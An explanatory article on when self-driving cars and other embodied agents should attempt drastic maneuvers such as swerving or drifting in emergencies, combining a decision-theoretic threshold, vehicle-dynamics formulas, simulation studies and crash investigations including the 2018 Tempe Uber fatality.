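# When an embodied agent should use drastic, unconventional maneuvers in an emergency

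## The choice a moving machine faces in an emergency

An embodied agent is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under its own control, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a small autonomous submarine. Occasionally it faces a danger that its routine actions cannot avert but a violent or unusual maneuver might. That maneuver can hurt people if the danger is not real, or if the machine has never performed the maneuver before and does it badly.

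A self-driving car is travelling at 72 km/h on a dry suburban road when a truck pulls out of a side street 18 metres ahead and blocks the lane. Even with excellent grip and no delay in reacting, the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so under full braking it would still hit the truck at roughly 25 km/h. A sharp swerve might avoid the truck if there is room beside it and nobody is standing there.

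Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a scene of this kind, a truck across a T-junction, at 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. Braking alone avoided the crash in 45% of them and evasive steering in 81%. The test cases may not resemble the mix of real emergencies, and the simulation assumed that the car's sensors had located the truck and the road correctly. Still, an extreme maneuver can prevent some crashes that ordinary braking cannot.

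The car's action in that second depends on its policy, the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Engineers typically train a policy on recorded or simulated driving, or let it practise and score the results. Training shifts the policy toward actions that earn a higher score, called the reward. Trucks that appear 18 metres ahead are rare in both the driving data and the practice. Some designers also subtract an impact penalty from the reward, in proportion to how far an action changes the world from a baseline, the action or course of events used for comparison. A swerve is a large change if the baseline is an uneventful drive, but perhaps a small one if the baseline is the wreck that would otherwise follow.

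A policy can be paired with a safety filter, a monitor that lets the policy act while a safe way out remains and otherwise hands control to a backup controller that is simpler or better tested. To check whether a way out remains, the filter needs some estimate of the reachable set, meaning all the states the vehicle could get to in a given time within its limits. For the car above, that set no longer includes being stopped in its lane short of the truck. This is a problem because an automated vehicle's standard fallback, its minimal risk maneuver, is usually a stop.

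### High energy and novelty

A maneuver can be drastic or unconventional without being both. A drastic maneuver is near or beyond the machine's normal limits of speed, force or stability. An unconventional, or novel, maneuver is rare or absent in the agent's training data and tests.

Slowing down behind a bus is neither drastic nor unconventional. Climbing a kerb at walking pace to let a fire engine through is unconventional for most self-driving cars, but it involves little energy. The automatic ground-collision avoidance in some fighter aircraft, which pulls a jet out of a dive, is drastic but thoroughly tested. A car that tries a learned J-turn (a fast spin that reverses its heading) for the first time on a public street is doing something both drastic and unconventional. Full braking is a borderline case because it can use all the grip the tyres have. It counts here as the conventional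 action, the best ordinary response available, because "conventional" describes how usual an action is, not how gentle.

Energy and novelty create different risks. Energy determines how much damage a mistake can do, and testing does not reduce the energy of a car at 72 km/h. The more novel a maneuver is, the less anyone knows about what will happen. Engineers call a situation, an action or a combination of the two out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained. The model's predictions there carry epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and can be reduced by collecting more. More data does not remove the uncertainty that comes from chance, such as a gust of wind halfway through the swerve.

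### When the maneuver is worth its risk

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The agent can take the best conventional action or the maneuver, and the danger can be real or not, which gives four expected losses:

| | Danger is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional action | C | about 0 |
| Maneuver | M | F |

M includes the chance that the maneuver fails and the car hits the truck anyway, or hits something else. F covers what happens when the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and swerves sharply to avoid it. The zero is an assumption, discussed further in the next part.

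The conventional action has an expected loss of pC. The maneuver has an expected loss of pM + (1 − p)F. The maneuver is the better choice when pM + (1 − p)F < pC, and rearranging gives:

p > F / (F + C − M)

This requires M < C. If the maneuver does no better than braking against a real danger, it isn't justified, however likely the danger is. Equivalently, the odds that the danger is real, p/(1 − p), must exceed F/(C − M), the harm of a needless maneuver divided by the harm that a needed one prevents.

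Suppose that C = 100, M = 30 and F = 10, in any unit of harm. The threshold is 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5%. A car with a well-tested swerve should therefore use it even when the truck is probably a false alarm, because swerving prevents 70 units of harm if the truck is real and adds only 10 if it isn't. If the swerve is untested, with M = 85 and F = 60, the threshold rises to 60/(60 + 15), or 80%. When the truck is equally likely to be real or a false alarm, the expected loss is 50 for braking, 20 for the tested swerve and 72.5 for the untested one.

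The numbers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Arab and colleagues rank losses on seven levels, from customer dissatisfaction to loss of life, and separate reversible from irreversible harm. This kind of ranking helps a designer sort hazards, but its levels can't be used directly in the formula because they don't measure how much worse a death is than an injury.

Engineers have used similar rules for some time. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) assigns one penalty to a missed collision and another to a false alarm, and bases the alarm on the probability of a collision. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in eleven, about 9%. This rule omits M because a warning cannot itself crash the car. *Evaluating the Benefit of Using Multiple Low-Cost Forward-Looking Sonar Beams* (2022), a study of small underwater vehicles, does include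 M. Its penalties for a correct intervention and for a false alarm both include the chance that the vehicle, in turning away, hits another obstacle outside the sonar's view. A swerving car could likewise hit a cyclist its sensors have missed.

The agent can compute the expected loss of each available maneuver and choose the one with the lowest. A later sonar study, *Use of a low-cost forward-looking sonar for collision avoidance in small AUVs* (2023), does this and assigns every collision the same loss, whichever action led to it. That simplification may suit a small submarine, but it would be wrong for a car, because a glancing blow at 25 km/h is far less severe than a head-on crash with oncoming traffic.

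### The right comparison

C is the loss from the best conventional action. The 2023 sonar study instead measures the loss from an unnecessary maneuver relative to continuing on the planned path, which is sensible if the only question is whether to leave the path. For the car, this reference would make the swerve look better than it is, because the swerve would get credit for preventing harm that braking could have prevented. For example, if driving into the truck without braking has a loss of 200 and full braking has a loss of 100, using 200 in place of C would give a threshold for the untested swerve of 60/(60 + 115), about 34%, when the correct threshold is 80%.

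Braking for a false alarm sometimes does almost no harm. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent four years investigating complaints that Teslas slowed for no visible reason with cruise control or a more advanced driving feature engaged. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, the reports covered 25,900 vehicles and typically described a loss of 10–20 mph over one to three seconds. The agency identified no collisions. However, drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a car without a driver.

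Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes may react to objects that are not there. Of 347 reports that may relate to the fault, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph. Hard braking can also hurt people inside a vehicle. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers injured test drivers at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, and that some needed months off work.

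If braking for a false alarm does harm K, F − K replaces F in both places in the rule. With K = 4, the threshold for the tested swerve falls from 12.5% to about 8%. But carrying on as before also becomes a serious option, and at low p it may beat both braking and swerving, so the lower threshold does not mean the car should swerve more freely at shadows.

### Risk to people outside the car

A swerve can move danger from the people in the car to people who had no part in the emergency. For example, the car may miss the truck but mount the pavement or enter the oncoming lane. C, M and F therefore have to include losses to everyone affected.

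Suppose the tested swerve's figures, M = 30 and F = 10, covered only the occupants, and the escape path crosses a busy pavement, which adds an expected loss of 50 for pedestrians. The pedestrians are there whether or not the truck is there, so the 50 is added to both figures. M becomes 80, F becomes 60, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to 75%.

Crash records for human drivers suggest that avoiding an object in the road can be deadly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris contributed to 319,724 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2018 through 2023. In 34,586 of them, about 11%, a driver avoided the object, usually by swerving, and then crashed. Those crashes caused 210 of the 433 deaths in debris-related crashes, or 49%. Per crash, they were nearly eight times as deadly as crashes in which a vehicle struck debris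 or debris struck a vehicle.

This is weaker evidence against swerving than it looks. Successful swerves don't get reported to the police, so the figures don't measure how often swerving fails. They also don't separate deaths among the drivers who swerved from deaths among others. Debris is a special case too, because hitting a mattress or a strip of tyre often does limited damage, unlike hitting a truck across the lane. When the damage is limited, C is small and quite possibly smaller than M, in which case the rule forbids the swerve at any p.

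Conventional maneuvers can also put others at risk. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked suddenly for a cat, after which several cars ran into the Waymo and each other. No person was hurt.

Adding up losses does not determine how to share them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) starts from the observation that road users can perceive the same risk differently. For example, an automated car that cuts in front of a slower vehicle may be objectively safe while the people in that vehicle perceive significant risk. The paper also discusses an earlier planning algorithm designed to distribute risk fairly among road users. The rule could reflect a similar concern by giving extra weight to harm to bystanders, who gain nothing from the maneuver. How much extra weight to give is an ethical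 choice that the formula cannot settle.

### Freezing and overreacting

The agent can freeze, sticking with a stop or some other ordinary action when p is above the threshold, or overreact, taking the maneuver when p is below it. Arab and colleagues list both errors among the unsafe control actions in their truck scenario. The car may fail to evade and hit the truck or another road user, or it may evade when no hazard exists and cause a rear-end collision or lose control. They also list timing errors, such as starting too late or ending the maneuver before the car has cleared the obstacle.

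Freezing can look cautious but still create danger. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) point out that staying behind another vehicle may carry little risk at first, but prolonged hesitation can make conditions less safe as traffic changes. Robotaxis froze in traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. Some cars, however, stopped and blocked traffic, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.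 A stopped car delays its passenger, but it could do far more harm to someone waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it.

Designers can usually make needless braking rarer by accepting more missed hazards, or the reverse. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) presents a last-resort monitor that brakes only after a hazard persists over consecutive sensor scans. In one set of simulations, it braked needlessly in 1.12% of the trials that required no braking, but missed 24.2% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. This trade-off is deliberate because the monitor backs up a main driving system that should already have dealt with most of those hazards. The same miss rate would be hard to justify in a system that was the car's only safeguard.

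Waiting for another scan also uses up the time in which a maneuver can work. In the simulations by Arab and colleagues, evasive steering always avoided the truck when more than 1.3 seconds remained before impact. With 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27% of cases. So while the car improves its estimate of p by gathering evidence, M rises toward C, which raises the threshold that p must exceed.

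## What steering, drifting and spinning can do that braking cannot

A car changes its speed or direction through the grip between its tyres and the road, and braking and steering draw on the same limited supply. Engineers call this limit the friction circle. For a single tyre, as Ilie, Cabral and Givigi explain in *Race to Recovery* (2026), the braking and sideways forces combined cannot exceed μF, where F is the load pressing the tyre onto the road and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. Arab and colleagues use a μ of about 1.0 for a dry road, 0.65 for a wet one, 0.35 for snow and 0.15 for ice. For the car as a whole, the limit is roughly

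a² + b² ≤ (μg)²

where a is the braking deceleration, b is the sideways acceleration and g is 9.81 m/s².

A car that is braking as hard as it can has no grip left for steering. Easing off to half the maximum braking force makes √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the maximum sideways force available.

### Stopping or moving over

If we treat the car as a point mass and consider only grip, braking at the limit decelerates it at μg, so it stops from speed v in a distance of v²/(2μg).

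To steer around an obstacle, the car has to move sideways by a distance y. It accelerates sideways at μg for half that distance, then equally hard the other way, so that it ends up travelling straight ahead again. Each half takes √(y/(μg)) seconds. At forward speed v, the maneuver takes 2v√(y/(μg)) of road.

With μ = 0.8 and y = 2 m, the distances are:

| Speed | Braking to a stop | Moving 2 m over and straightening out | Moving 2 m over, still going sideways |
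|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 10 m | 7 m |
| 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 16 m | 16 m | 11 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 20 m | 14 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 57 m | 30 m | 21 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance but only doubles the steering distance, because moving over takes about one second at any speed. The two distances are equal at v = 4√(μgy), which is just under 16 m/s, or 57 km/h. Below that speed the car should brake, and above it there are emergencies that only steering can avoid. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a similar figure from a 2006 analysis by Hattori, Ono and Hosoe, who found that either braking or steering alone was enough up to 18.6 m/s (67 km/h). The speed depends on grip (μ) and on how far the car has to move sideways (y). With y = 2.75 m, the formula would also give 18.6 m/s.

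In the last column of the table, the car no longer has to straighten out before it reaches the obstacle. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020), which calculates the room a car needs to swerve around a braking vehicle, similarly measures the distance to the point where the car has moved far enough sideways to clear that vehicle. Dropping the requirement to straighten out makes steering look better and lowers the crossover to about 40 km/h. But the car then passes the obstacle while moving sideways at 5.6 m/s and needs another 2 m of clear road on the far side to stop that motion.

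In the example of the truck 18 m ahead, the car was travelling at 72 km/h with μ close to 1. It could move over about 2 m and straighten out before reaching the truck, or nearly 4 m if it was still moving sideways when it got there. Whether either is enough depends on how much of the road the truck blocks.

Steering has an even greater advantage over braking on slippery roads, at least in theory. On snow with μ = 0.35, stopping from 30 m/s takes 131 m, while moving over takes 46 m.

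The car can also brake while it steers. If it starts at 30 m/s and brakes at half the limit throughout the swerve, moving 2 m sideways still takes about 30 m of road, because the lower speed makes up for the weaker sideways force. The car also finishes the swerve about 15 km/h slower. Braking and steering are therefore only partly alternatives, although combining them makes the car harder to control.

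### What the formulas leave out

The formulas measure distance from the moment the tyres reach full force. Before then, the car has to detect the obstacle, choose a response and move its brakes or steering. At 30 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay adds 3 m to both distances.

Choosing a maneuver can be slow. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a small electric car responds when an obstacle suddenly appears. In the hardest test, at 7 m/s with 1.4 seconds to impact, the main planner, which repeatedly solves an optimization problem to find the best path, found no workable solution. A simple backup plan avoided the obstacle by steering close to the car's limit. Delays in the GPS signal also slowed the car's return to its original path. The car had almost 10 m in which to stop, and braking from 7 m/s takes only about 3 m on a road with μ = 0.8. The experiment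 is therefore evidence about the limits of onboard computing, not about whether the car needed to swerve.

Tyres also take time to build up force. The steering formula assumes that the car can switch instantly from full force in one direction to full force in the other. A real car has to turn its wheels, rotate its body and shift its weight from one side to the other, and each of these can upset its balance.

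In *On the Benefits of Torque Vectoring for Automated Collision Avoidance*, Bertipaglia, Tavernini and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that had to swerve around one obstacle and then another. The car used torque vectoring, which drives or brakes each wheel separately to help the car turn or to steady it. On a high-friction road, it avoided both obstacles at up to 73 km/h, about 7.5% faster than a version without torque vectoring.

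The controller was much less reliable when its model of the car was slightly wrong. The researchers ran 11,000 simulations with random changes to the car's mass, tyres and motors, mostly within 15% of the expected values. The car hit an obstacle or left the road in 31.2% of them. It failed in 38.5% of another 3,000 simulations, which included realistic errors in locating the car and the obstacles. Sideways grip and the sideways position of the obstacle mattered most. Bertipaglia's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Control of Evasive Manoeuvres for Automated Driving*, includes this work and adds that most failures involved combinations of errors far from the expected values. Even so, a swerve at the limit leaves little room for ordinary differences between cars or road surfaces.

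The formulas also assume that the 2 m beside the car is free. A car in the next lane, a cyclist or a ditch can make a physically possible swerve worse than hitting the obstacle. Braking in the lane needs no extra width, and it reduces the speed of the crash if the car can't stop in time. A car that uses all its grip to steer and still hits something does so at nearly its original speed.

### Past the stable limit

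Human drivers tend to brake first and steer rapidly only at high speed, according to *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026). This roughly matches the formulas, but the paper also reports that large, abrupt steering at high speed often makes a car unstable.

A tyre produces sideways force when it points at an angle to its direction of travel. As Ilie and colleagues describe, the force rises with this angle, peaks near the friction limit and then falls as the tyre starts to slide. In ordinary driving, all four tyres stay well below the peak. In a drift, the driver deliberately pushes tyres, usually the rear ones, past the peak, so the car travels in one direction while pointing in another. The sideslip angle is the angle between these two directions. The driver holds the drift by continually adjusting the steering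 and throttle.

Most modern cars have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a slide from developing. It does this because most average drivers cannot manage a sliding car. *Enhanced Active Safety Through Integrated Autonomous Drifting and Direct Yaw Moment Control* (Stano, Tavernini and colleagues, 2024) argues that preventing slides is too conservative for an automated car, which could have the skills of a racing driver.

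Drifting can turn the body of the car quickly, which helps when the car has to get around a tight corner. It does not enlarge the friction circle, and a sliding tyre gives somewhat less sideways force than one at peak grip.

Stano and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left at a crossroads and about to hit a line of passing vehicles. With normal stability control, two conventional controllers kept the sideslip angle below about 5 degrees, turned too wide and hit the traffic at 30 and 32 km/h. The researchers then relaxed the stability limits and let a new controller adjust the steering and the braking of individual wheels. The car slid to an angle of more than 20 degrees, turned more tightly and missed the traffic. On a slippery road (μ = 0.55), the new controller again avoided the crash, with a sideslip angle above 40 degrees.

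Their controller drifted only when that helped it follow the path. When the researchers gave it a target sideslip angle, the car crashed at 21 km/h with a mild target and at 31 km/h with one meant to force a drift. So drifting was useful as a by-product of turning hard, but aiming for it made things worse.

Straight-line braking also avoided the traffic, with 57 cm to spare, but it left the car standing across the road, where another vehicle could hit it. The case for drifting here therefore depends on preventing a possible second crash, and the researchers did not estimate how likely that crash was. With the new controller, the car collided in about 20% of 500 simulations in which its weight, tyres, grip and sensor readings varied. It collided in all 500 with a conventional controller, but the researchers did not report a figure for straight-line braking.

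### Drifting on test tracks

Real cars can drift under precise computer control. Stanford Dynamic Design Lab's *Vehicle Dynamics and Control At The Limits of Handling* describes a programme that studies racing drivers so that automated cars can use all the available friction in an emergency. Toyota Research Institute has shown a modified Toyota Supra drifting around an obstacle on a track. In 2024, the institute and Stanford demonstrated two automated cars drifting together, one close behind the other. These demonstrations don't show how often such control would work when an obstacle appears without warning on an ordinary road.

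Bertipaglia's drift controller did less well on a standard BMW M3 with unmodified hardware. In 420 runs, the controller consistently got the car into a drift but held it there in only a few. The power-steering motor, designed for gentle tasks such as automatic lane changes, was too weak to turn the front wheels as commanded, and the car spun. Bertipaglia then had a human steer while the computer controlled the engine's torque, and together they held the drift. The thesis tests steady drifting and leaves obstacle avoidance during a drift for future work.

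Controlled spins have a similar problem. Ilie and colleagues describe earlier research by Li and colleagues in which a real vehicle avoided a head-on collision by drifting through a U-turn. The maneuver worked in conditions where automatic emergency braking and steering fail. But it took so much computation that the researchers had to plan the path in advance, which is impossible when a truck pulls out unexpectedly. The J-turn requires similarly precise control.

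### The truck at the T-junction

The T-junction study by Arab and colleagues also separates ordinary swerving from drifting. They ran 1,880 simulations with the car moving at 30–72 km/h, 0.25–2.95 seconds from impact, on surfaces with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1.0. The truck always moved at 10 km/h.

The 1,165 cases mentioned earlier form a detailed grid of speeds and times on a high-friction road. Separating the two kinds of steering gives:

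| | Emergency braking | Swerving without drifting | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% | 81% |
| Mean residual impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.3 km/h | 9.0 km/h |

Steering provided nearly all the benefit, and drifting added almost nothing. This makes physical sense because a car that only has to move a few metres sideways gains little from turning its body sharply, whereas the car in the crossroads simulation had to complete a tight turn.

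It is unclear whether the average impact speeds count avoided collisions as impacts at 0 km/h. If they do, drifting halved the average by preventing crashes, and the collisions that still happened averaged about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with drifting. The higher figure wouldn't mean that drifting made any particular crash worse, because the crashes it fails to prevent are probably those with the highest speeds or the least warning.

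Steering helped at every speed. At 57–72 km/h, swerving succeeded in 46% of cases and braking in 18%. (Elsewhere the paper reports a braking success rate of zero above about 56 km/h, which conflicts with this breakdown and with the stopping formula.) The time left also made a large difference. With 0.7–1.3 seconds left, swerving succeeded in 77% of cases and braking in 47%.

The car could usually either avoid a collision completely or do nothing to soften it. Stopping or sliding could make an unavoidable collision less severe in only 22 of the 1,165 cases. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the junction, which makes stopping and steering about equally difficult. A different road layout could give the car more chances to soften a crash.

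Steering and drifting work only with enough grip and space. With one second to impact and a friction coefficient (μ) below 0.3, no strategy avoided the truck at any speed tested. This is consistent with the formulas, by which moving 2 m sideways at μ = 0.3 takes 1.2 seconds, even without straightening out. In eight tests of road width, swerving and drifting always avoided the truck when the gap was wide. When it was narrow, they never did, while braking worked in half the cases.

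The simulations used a rapidly exploring random tree, a planner that grows branching paths from the car's current position, partly at random, and searches for one that reaches safety. This is a good way to map where an escape exists under the assumed physics. The fine grid also matters because a version with only 25 simulations misplaced the boundary between escape and collision by up to half a second.

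A real car might not be able to follow the path the planner finds, because the vehicle and crash models were simplified and the simulation left out sensor errors. The comparison also contained no false alarms, so its results bear on C and M, the losses when the danger is real, but not on F, the loss from a needless maneuver. The 81% is best read as an estimate of how often a way out is physically possible in this scene.

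### Commitment

A swerve is harder to abandon than braking, which a car can stop at any moment and then carry on more slowly. Halfway through the 2 m swerve at 30 m/s, the car has moved 1 m sideways and is travelling sideways at 4 m/s. Stopping that sideways motion takes all its grip for another half a second, during which it moves the remaining metre. If the car detects a cyclist in its new path at the halfway point, it can no longer avoid entering that path.

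Sliding leaves even fewer options. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) notes that a drifting car loses direct control of its heading. Ilie and colleagues explain that a steady drift is also unstable, so the controller has to keep correcting the steering and throttle to hold it. Letting go of the controls is not a safe way to cancel the maneuver, because from many sliding states the car would move further from stable driving.

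In a two-obstacle simulation by Bertipaglia and colleagues, a car without torque vectoring avoided the first obstacle but reached a sideslip angle of more than 15 degrees. It then braked hard, slowing to 13 m/s, and still hit the second obstacle. With torque vectoring, the angle peaked at 7.5 degrees, and the car kept enough control to get past both.

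## Judging whether the danger is real and where the way out lies

A car cannot easily abandon a swerve, so before starting one it needs to estimate how likely a crash is (p in the decision rule) and which way is clear. The danger is real only if something is there and will end up in the car's way, which rules out a shadow or a cyclist who stops at the kerb.

Suppose the sensor readings imply a 90% chance that an object is real, and a real object would have a 50% chance of entering the lane. Then p is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Better cameras and radar can raise the first probability towards 100%, but the second depends on what another road user does next.

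### Time to collision

The simplest measure of urgency is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A stopped truck 18 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s is 0.9 seconds away. The calculation assumes that nobody changes speed or direction, so it can give an equally short time for an oncoming car that is about to follow a bend and pass safely.

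Time to collision is more useful when compared with the time each maneuver needs. By the earlier formulas, a car travelling at 30 m/s with μ = 0.8 has to start braking 1.9 seconds before impact to stop in time, but can wait until 1.0 second before impact to start a 2 m swerve. If it can swerve, it has another 0.9 seconds to watch before committing. At 20 m/s the extra time is only about a quarter of a second.

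*Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses this idea. The system plans a set of paths, discards any that leave the free space or hit something, and ranks the rest. It starts the chosen path at the last moment when steering can still prevent the crash, a limit called time to evade. Starting this late should reduce needless swerves, but it leaves little margin if the road has less grip than the system estimated. The system also takes the free space and the predicted movements of other road users as given, so it decides when to swerve but doesn't estimate p.

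### Mapping the ways out

Reachable sets can show where the free space will be. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a study of human drivers by researchers at Waymo and the University of Leeds, explains the method. The computer starts with a car's current position, speed and heading. It applies every combination of steering, braking and acceleration the car can perform for a short time step, records the resulting states, and repeats the process from each of them, in this study up to four seconds ahead.

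The computer does the same for the other vehicle, then removes from the car's set every state that overlaps with one the other vehicle could occupy at that time. The remaining states make up the drivable area, which the car can use without risking a collision as long as the assumptions about both vehicles are right.

The researchers assumed that the driver's car could accelerate sideways at up to 6 m/s² and that an oncoming car could do so at up to 4 m/s² towards its own lane. A constant sideways acceleration a moves a car by ½at² in t seconds. If we ignore any sideways speed the cars already have and the time their tyres need to build up force, the possible movements are:

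| Time until the cars meet | Oncoming car could move | Driver's car could move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 8 m | 12 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.75 m |

Two seconds before a possible collision, the oncoming car could still end up almost anywhere across a two-lane road, so few places are certain to be clear. Half a second before, its position at impact is nearly fixed, but the driver's car can hardly move out of the way in the time left. The best moment to commit to a maneuver is usually somewhere in between.

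An empty drivable area means that no path is safe against everything the other vehicle might do, but a crash isn't certain. The car still has to choose an action, so it needs to know which of the other vehicle's possible movements are likely.

In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) use predicted movements instead of all possible ones. They count the nearby places a car can safely reach, then repeat the count with one road user removed. That road user's threat score is the increase divided by the number of places the car could reach on an empty road. For example, if the car could reach 100 places on an empty road, 40 in the current traffic and 90 in the same traffic without a truck, the truck's score is (90 − 40)/100, or 0.5.

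This score can identify a vehicle that is closing off escape routes before any collision is imminent. In 1,000 simulated hazardous scenes, a controller that braked, accelerated or changed lanes to keep the score low reduced crashes from 565 to 128. But the score depends on accurate predictions. If the car wrongly predicts that a truck will stop, the map will show an escape route that the truck is about to block.

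### One oncoming car, three paths

Johnson and colleagues put 64 drivers in a simulator and asked them to drive at 40 mph (about 65 km/h) on a suburban two-lane road. After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving, an oncoming car left its lane. If the driver did nothing, the two cars would collide 5.15 seconds later. Each driver faced only one emergency, because people who have already been through one tend to expect another.

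The oncoming car followed one of three paths:

| Path of the oncoming car | Clear way out | Avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Steep: across the driver's lane to the roadside | Towards the centre of the road | 19 of 21 |
| Shallow: partly into the lane, near the centre line | Towards the roadside | 20 of 21 |
| Medium: into the middle of the lane, straight at the driver | None | 3 of 22 |

All three groups had the same time to collision when the oncoming car began to move, but on the medium path drivers could not tell whether it would keep coming or return to its lane. Some braked first, some steered towards the centre, and some steered towards the roadside and then changed their minds. The three who escaped all steered towards the centre without braking, and two then ran off the edge of the road while trying to straighten out.

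The reachable sets match this pattern. On the steep and shallow paths, the drivable area disappeared when the oncoming car crossed the line, then reappeared once that car could no longer block one side of the road. On the medium path, it never reappeared in the illustrated example.

This match depends partly on the researchers' assumption that the oncoming car would not swerve any further towards the roadside. They assumed this because drivers probably expect a straying car to return to its lane. Without that assumption, the way out on the shallow path would usually have opened much later. The simulator was fairly basic and nobody was in physical danger, so the difference between the three groups is more reliable than the exact crash rates.

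A computer's faster reactions would only partly help on the medium path. The drivers typically began to brake or steer 3.5 to 4 seconds after the oncoming car started to move, which left them less than two seconds. An automated car could respond sooner, but it would know just as little about what the other driver intended. It would have an advantage later, if it could recognise which side was opening up and turn that way within a few tenths of a second.

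### Hindsight

On the medium path, steering towards the centre worked because the researchers had programmed the other car to stay in the driver's lane. If it had turned back, the three drivers who escaped would probably have crashed, and several of the others would have escaped. Calling the three right and the others wrong would be hindsight bias, or judging a decision by information available only afterwards.

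Johnson and colleagues argue that earlier research made this mistake. Several studies described steering in the same direction as an intruding vehicle as irrational, and one called it "swerving into danger". But in many of those experiments the vehicle always kept crossing the driver's path, so steering that way was bound to seem a bad choice. On the shallow path in the new study, steering that way saved nearly everyone.

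Lechner and Malaterre had already noticed the problem in a 1991 simulator experiment, which Johnson and colleagues summarise. A stationary car pulled out from the right at a junction and stopped in the driver's path, 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 seconds before the driver would reach it. About 80% of the drivers hit it. Drivers with more time tended to brake or steer behind the car, while those with less tended to swerve in front of it without braking. The results changed significantly when Lechner and Malaterre worked out what would have happened if the other car had moved differently.

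The drivers in 1991 reacted within about a second, so they had one to two seconds left to act. Drivers in the newer study had about as long, yet only 3 of the 42 on the steep and shallow paths crashed. The comparison is rough because the simulators, speeds and road layouts differed, and a car that stops across a lane is harder to get around. Still, it suggests that the time remaining doesn't predict the chance of escape well unless the driver also knows where the gap will be.

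Engineers who review an automated car's swerves also risk judging the decision by its outcome. A swerve may have been a good decision even if the pedestrian then stopped at the kerb, or reckless even if the car hit no one. A fairer review would start from what the sensors had recorded when the car committed to the swerve, simulate the different ways the scene could have continued, and weight each by its probability.

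### The price of another look

Waiting for another sensor scan can prevent a needless swerve, but it uses up time. Suppose that p is already high enough to justify swerving and that one more scan would settle the matter. Swerving now has an expected loss of pM + (1 − p)F, where M is the loss from swerving when the danger is real and F is the loss when it isn't. Waiting has an expected loss of pM′, where M′ is the loss from a later swerve. Waiting is better when:

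M′ − M < F(1 − p)/p

In the earlier example of the tested swerve, M was 30 and F was 10. If p is 30%, the car should wait only when the delay adds less than about 23 to M, and if p is 80%, that limit drops to 2.5.

If the agent waits so long that swerving is no better than braking, M′ equals C, the loss from braking. The condition then holds only when p is below the original threshold for swerving, so waiting that long is the same as deciding not to swerve.

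Real scans rarely give a definite answer, so they are less useful than this formula implies. The car can make waiting less dangerous by braking while it scans. In the Leeds simulator, drivers facing the steep path most often braked first and steered once the gap appeared. But braking also uses grip and changes where the vehicles meet, and on the medium path none of the drivers who braked escaped.

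How much a single alarm should raise p depends on how rare emergencies are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, p after an alarm is only about 9%, because false alarms far outnumber correct ones. A second, independent alarm that is equally accurate would raise p to about 91%.

Independent evidence is hard to get, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one camera frame will probably look like one in the next, but combining different kinds of evidence can still help. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested a hazard detector that compares driving video with written descriptions. When the detector required both a general hazard signal and a more specific one, such as debris on the road, it raised no alarms in 70% of normal driving clips, compared with 34% for the simpler versions, though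 it also detected slightly fewer real hazards.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, during a test drive. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept tracking her until the crash, but it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions. It then predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next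 lane. So the system had good evidence that something was there but was badly wrong about where she was going.

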